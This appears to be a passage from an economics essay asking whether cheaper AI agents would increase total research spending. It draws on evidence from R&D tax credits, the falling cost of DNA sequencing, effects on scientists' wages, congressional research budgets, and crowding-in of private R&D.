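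Spending on human researchers could rise or fall. If agents can do everything people do, people compete with something that costs a tenth as much. If people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, they belong with the other inputs in the table, and spending on them could more than double. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, point out that a new substitute does not necessarily reduce spending on the thing it replaces. Motor vehicles took over most of the work that horses did, but people still spend a good deal on horses. That spending depended on a growing economy, though. If a university with a flat budget adds AI, it has to cut its payroll or something else.

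### Evidence from research tax credits

Research tax credits are the closest thing to a large trial of cheaper research. A company that spends $100 on R&D and gets $20 back in lower taxes has paid $80, so economists can see how much more research companies do when the government lowers its cost. The studies generally count R&D spending before tax relief, so they measure how much research a company does rather than what it pays. If each dollar of relief brings one more dollar of research, the company's own spending stays the same, and the elasticity is 1.

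*How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (Hall and van Reenen, 1999) reviewed the evidence up to the late 1990s. Studies of US companies in the 1980s mostly found an elasticity of about 1 or perhaps slightly more, meaning that a 1% fall in the cost of R&D raised the amount companies did by about 1%. Companies took time to respond, and studies of the first years after the US R&D tax credit began in 1981 found smaller effects. In one Canadian study, the long-run effect was almost 20 times the short-run effect.

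Some of the measured increase may not be real, because a new tax credit gives a company a reason to classify more of its ordinary expenses as research. One survey found that the share of R&D that companies counted as qualifying grew sharply in the credit's first year. Hall and van Reenen suspect that accounting explains part of that growth, because it happened so quickly.

A more recent study, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022), found a much stronger response. In 2008 the British government doubled the size limit for its more generous research tax relief, from €43 million of assets to €86 million. The study compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it, which should have been similar in other ways. Those below the limit went on to spend about £63,000 a year more on R&D than those above it, compared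 with an average of £74,000 before the change. The relief cut qualifying companies' after-tax cost of using R&D from £0.19 to £0.15 per pound invested. The implied elasticity is 4.1, and the results rule out anything below 1.4.

These were fairly small companies, and the effect was concentrated in industries where firms tend to be short of cash. For such a company, tax relief both lowers the price of research and provides money that a bank might not lend. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying their result to companies of all sizes.

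Larger companies seem to respond much less to R&D tax relief. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, used company records from 19 OECD countries between 2000 and 2021 to find out why studies of individual firms report elasticities of 1.5 to 4 while national studies report about 0.5. One reason is that national studies had assumed that all eligible companies receive the relief, when fewer than half of the companies doing R&D in an average country and industry do. Most of the remaining gap comes from company size. The elasticity was above 1.5 for small and medium-sized firms that do relatively little R&D, but close to zero for large firms that do a lot of it. These large firms are only 6% of companies doing R&D, but they account for over half of the spending.

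Across all companies, Appelt and colleagues find that a dollar of tax relief brings about 60 cents of extra research, so companies' own spending falls by about 40 cents. If cheaper AI had the same effect, companies would do more research and spend less on it.

A price cut in one place can also attract research from somewhere else. Wilson, in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, studied tax credits offered by US states between 1981 and 2004. A state's own R&D responded strongly, with a long-run elasticity of about 2.5, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. AI labor becomes cheaper everywhere at about the same time, so the much smaller national response is a better guide to its effect.

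### From small price cuts to large ones

Applying the British elasticity to a 90% price cut gives an absurd result. A company that spent £74,000 a year on R&D would raise its spending about 1,260-fold, to £93 million, which is more than the total assets of a company at the size limit. Elasticities measured on price cuts of around 20% apply only near companies' current level of research.

Later price cuts may have a weaker effect on research spending. The first cut lets a company that is short of cash carry out good projects it already had in mind, but by the third or fourth it may have run out of them. British tax relief covers materials as well as staff, while cheaper AI mainly lowers the cost of labor. A company that expects AI to be far cheaper next year also has a reason to wait, which it would not have with a stable tax credit.

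Competition could weaken the response too. When AI gets cheaper, a company's rivals can also do more research, so a new product may not keep its lead for as long. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models this effect. AI at first encourages companies to combine more distant ideas, but beyond a certain level of automation, the threat from rivals can push them toward safer, smaller improvements. The model covers the kind of research companies choose, not how much they spend, but a shorter lead would also make a company less willing to pay for research in general.

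As improvements to computer chips became far more expensive, companies spent far more on research to keep getting them. Goldschlag and Ozimek, economists at the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, cite research finding that it now takes 18 times as much research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years as it did in 1971. Buyers with a low elasticity respond to rising prices this way, which suggests that these companies might spend less if improvements became cheap. But the chip market also grew enormously over those decades, which would have led companies to spend more anyway.

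A very large price cut can also create uses nobody considers at today's prices. A laboratory would not pay a postdoc to reanalyze every dataset in its field, but it might spend a few hundred dollars to have an AI agent do it. Researchers cannot estimate how much demand of this kind exists from responses to small tax credits. Hall and van Reenen thought the elasticity was unlikely to stay the same across very different periods or countries.

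### When extra money raises pay

Spending more on research does not always buy much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US wage data to show that federal research spending raises scientists' pay, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The number of scientists changes little in the short run, so agencies and companies with more money bid against each other for the same people. Goolsbee estimates that studies may overstate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50% because they usually ignore this rise in pay. If such a study finds 10% more research, the true increase would be about 7% or 8%.

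Companies that get no federal money also have to match the higher salaries and can then afford less research, so public spending partly replaces private research.

The British results suggest that higher pay for scientists does not absorb all of the extra R&D spending. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues find that patents rose along with spending, which would not have happened if companies had only paid the same scientists more. They also argue that scientists can move to Britain from abroad, which makes the supply of scientists there less fixed.

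AI labor should be less prone to this problem than human labor. Training a physicist takes about a decade, while a provider can add chips within a year or two, and more efficient models get more work out of the chips it already has. Over a few months, though, the number of chips is nearly fixed. If every research agency tried to double its AI spending at once, some of the money would go to higher computing prices, much as it went to physicists' salaries.

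Extra money could also raise the pay of the people who direct the agents. If a funder can buy a thousand agents in an afternoon but only a few hundred scientists in a field can judge their results, those scientists become more valuable. Part of a larger budget would then go to raising their pay, so the wage effect that Goolsbee found would recur in the part of the budget that pays for directing agents.

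### What happened to spending on DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing is a useful test because its price fell by much more than 90%. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, part of NIH, tracked costs at the sequencing centers it funded. A human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $6,500 in 2012 and $560 in 2021.

Total spending is harder to establish, but the revenue of Illumina, the US company that came to dominate the market, is a rough guide. It rose from $1.15 billion in 2012 to $4.5 billion in 2021. The price fell about 12-fold while spending rose about fourfold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6.

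That is probably too high. Illumina took business from other companies in those years, and it also sells products other than sequencers. Doctors began using sequencing for prenatal tests and cancer care, so much of the new money came from patients and insurers instead of research budgets. The technology also became faster and easier to use, so it is hard to know how much of the growth came from the lower price.

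The earlier price falls seem to have raised spending much less in proportion. Between 2001 and 2012, the price of sequencing fell nearly 15,000-fold. If the world spent $300 million on sequencing in 2001, then with an elasticity of 1.5 it would have spent about $36 billion in 2012, over 30 times Illumina's revenue. The true elasticity in those years was probably closer to 1.1 or 1.2.

More recently, spending has stopped growing. In 2022 Illumina launched a machine that it said could sequence a genome for about $200, but its 2024 revenue of $4.4 billion was slightly lower than its revenue in 2021. Competition and weak sales in China explain part of the decline.

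If demand for AI labor had an elasticity of 1.2 and its price fell tenfold a year, buyers would want about 16 times as much AI labor each year as the year before, and would spend 1.6 times as much on it. A 16-fold increase is very fast, but less than the 25-fold forecast.

Cheap sequencing also shifted costs to analysis. In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis warned of a "$1,000 genome" that would need a "$100,000 analysis", because people still had to interpret the data. AI agents could similarly shift research costs to testing what they propose.

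Cheaper sequencing also did not lead Congress to spend much more on medical research overall. Adjusted for inflation, NIH's budget fell for about a decade from 2003, while sequencing became thousands of times cheaper. Scientists bought far more sequencing, but largely with money that NIH would have had anyway.

### Do legislatures pay more for better research?

Congress sets a public agency's budget for the year in advance, so if AI makes some projects cheaper, the agency generally spends the savings on other research. Within that year, its demand for research has an elasticity of 1 almost by definition. Spending in later years depends on whether legislators respond to cheaper research by voting for more of it or by cutting the budget.

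The case for voting more money for research is strong, because research seems to benefit society far more than it costs. In a simple calculation, the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers considered what would happen if a country stopped all R&D for one year. It would save about 2.7% of GDP but lose a year's growth, leaving its income about 1.8% lower in every later year. Discounted at 5% a year, that loss is worth 36% of one year's GDP, or about $13 for every dollar saved.

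This assumes that all growth comes from R&D and arrives immediately. Jones and Summers also allow for delays and for the investment needed to put new ideas to use, and still find it hard to get the return below $4 per dollar. But Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that such an average combines public and private research, so it can't show whether government research has a higher or lower return than private research.

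*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates the return to government research separately. Fieldhouse and Mertens collected the yearly budgets of five large US research agencies since 1947 and tracked productivity after budget changes that were not caused by economic conditions. When more civilian funding raised the stock of government R&D by 1%, business productivity was eventually about 0.2% higher. They estimate that civilian research returns 140% to 210% a year, and they found no clear productivity gain from defense research within 15 years.

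If those returns are even roughly right, Congress has passed up very good investments for decades. High returns have evidently not been enough to win larger budgets, so even higher returns may not be either. One reason may be that the gain in productivity becomes clear only after eight to 15 years, when many of the legislators who voted for the money have left office.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also read budget documents, speeches and newspaper reports to find out why budgets changed. Of 257 large changes, about two thirds were increases. Forty-six were responses to short-run economic conditions, including stimulus packages and cuts to fight inflation. Most of the others served a particular purpose, such as building missile submarines, landing on the Moon or reducing deaths from cancer, and some were part of long-term efforts to reduce the deficit. The reasons Fieldhouse and Mertens describe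 are mostly about what the research is for, though they did not test whether Congress responds to cheaper research.

AI could raise or lower research spending by making funders' goals easier to reach. If AI agents made a cure for Alzheimer's disease look possible within ten years, Congress might pay for a large program that it would not fund today. Cheaper research could also let an agency reach its goal sooner, and Congress might then reduce or end its funding, as it cut NASA's after the Moon landing.

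Goldschlag and Ozimek give another reason for doubt, citing research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed US companies for more than four decades and found that a research dollar produces at least as many ideas as it used to. Economic growth has been weak anyway, because something else is holding companies back. If AI multiplied ideas without fixing that, legislators who voted to fund research in the hope of growth might be disappointed.

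### The case for cutting the budget

A government short of money may see cheaper research mainly as a chance to save. When NIH announced the overhead cap in February 2025, before the courts blocked it, the agency said publicly that the change would save more than $4 billion a year. In its formal notice, NIH instead emphasized that as much money as possible should go directly to research. The savings could have funded more research or allowed a smaller budget, and NIH suggested both.

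That May, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the National Academy of Sciences that more money had not meant more discovery. He was talking about past spending, but an official could easily extend his point to AI labor. If money was never the main obstacle and AI now makes each project cheaper, a smaller budget might seem like enough. The White House also proposed cutting NIH's budget by about 40% for fiscal year 2026, but Congress raised it by 1%.

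With government research budgets already shrinking across the OECD, finance ministries would probably welcome evidence that the same work costs less. Suppose an agency spends $1 billion a year, 44% of it on wages, and agents do half of the paid work at a tenth of the cost. The same research would cost $802 million. A finance ministry could take back the $198 million and correctly argue that it had not cut any research. The agency could argue that it should keep the money because research had become a better investment. The estimates of social returns support the agency's argument, but the ministry would decide how much funding it gets.

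### Does public money draw in private money?

Even if public budgets stay flat, total research spending could rise if public research encourages companies to do more of their own. Using data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) finds that when government-funded R&D in an industry or company rises by 10%, privately funded R&D rises by 5% to 6%.

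Governments may give more money to industries that would have grown anyway, which would make public funding look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, Moretti and colleagues used predicted changes in defense research, which depend more on military priorities than on an industry's prospects. They also found that more public funding in one country raised private R&D in the same industry in other countries.

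Fieldhouse and Mertens find a weaker effect in US data. Private R&D rose only a little after increases in civilian research budgets. It rose more after increases in defense budgets, but that gain later reversed. A civilian agency such as NIH should therefore not count on companies matching its AI spending. The two studies may differ partly because of what they measure. Defense contracts often go to companies with their own research staff, while much civilian money goes to universities.

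Both studies also measure what happens when governments spend more. If NIH got twice as much research for the same spending, companies would have more discoveries to build on, but we don't know whether they would respond as they do to higher public spending. They might even do less research, if agents in public laboratories did work that companies would otherwise have paid for.

### Will the AI go to research at all?

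Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most AI will do ordinary work. US labor productivity grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of that by official estimates, and Epoch AI estimates about the same for public R&D from an early version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's work. Together they account for only about 20% of the growth. Investment in buildings and machines accounts for about half, and better management and learning on the job account for much of the rest.

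Companies also keep only part of what their research is worth, because competitors copy it and customers benefit from it. A company with a fixed amount of computing would often earn more by having agents do office work rather than research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, so the market for automating ordinary jobs is far larger.

The growth figures hold up fairly well. The latest version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's paper attributes a fifth of productivity growth to government R&D, measured after allowing for investment. Epoch AI had used a quarter, but the difference barely changes the total. If R&D explains only 20% of growth, the simple version of Jones and Summers's calculation gives a return of less than $3 per dollar instead of $13, which would still make research a good investment.

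The argument about how much of the return companies keep is weaker as a prediction about spending. Appelt and colleagues cite an estimate that companies earn a 21% return on their R&D, while society as a whole earns 55%. By that estimate, companies keep nearly two fifths of the return, which is enough for them to fund most of the world's research.

Cheaper labor can also make research profitable when a company keeps only a small part of the research's value. Suppose a project costs $1 million, is worth $3 million to society and would earn the company $700,000, so the company would not do it today. If labor is 66% of the cost and becomes 90% cheaper, the project costs $406,000 and the company makes a profit. How much spending rises depends on how many projects like this there are, and nobody has counted them.

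Boussaid and colleagues expect the number of hypotheses and analyses to explode when running an experiment costs almost nothing. They call this a "Jevons Paradox of R&D", after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal because people found so many new uses for steam power.

But a huge increase in the number of hypotheses would not show that spending had risen. In the first table above, the laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5 buys three times as much AI labor but spends two thirds less. Jevons's paradox requires an elasticity above 1, and Boussaid and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity. The tax credit studies estimate that it is above 1 for small companies and well below 1 for large ones. For sequencing, it seems to have been somewhat above 1 for about 20 years.

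AI sales offer some support for the optimists. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the summer of 2026 even as businesses paid less for each token. If nothing else had changed, that would mean an elasticity above 1. But the models also improved and many customers were new, so the lower price explains only part of the growth. Also, most of this spending was not on research.

Epoch AI also argues that AI will automate most ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that only six require just abstract reasoning. The most important task on the list, handling toxic materials safely, requires more. This is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon run a medical laboratory alone. It matters less for a research budget, because a laboratory can buy agents to write papers and grant applications, two of the six tasks, while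 people do the rest.

Research could gain a great deal even if nearly all AI is used for ordinary work. AI developers' revenue may reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If research accounted for 5% of that revenue, roughly its share of US spending on labor, it would be spending $50 billion a year on AI, equal to 1.3% of the world's R&D spending. At $10,000 each, that would buy five million researcher-equivalents, about half the number of human researchers in the world.
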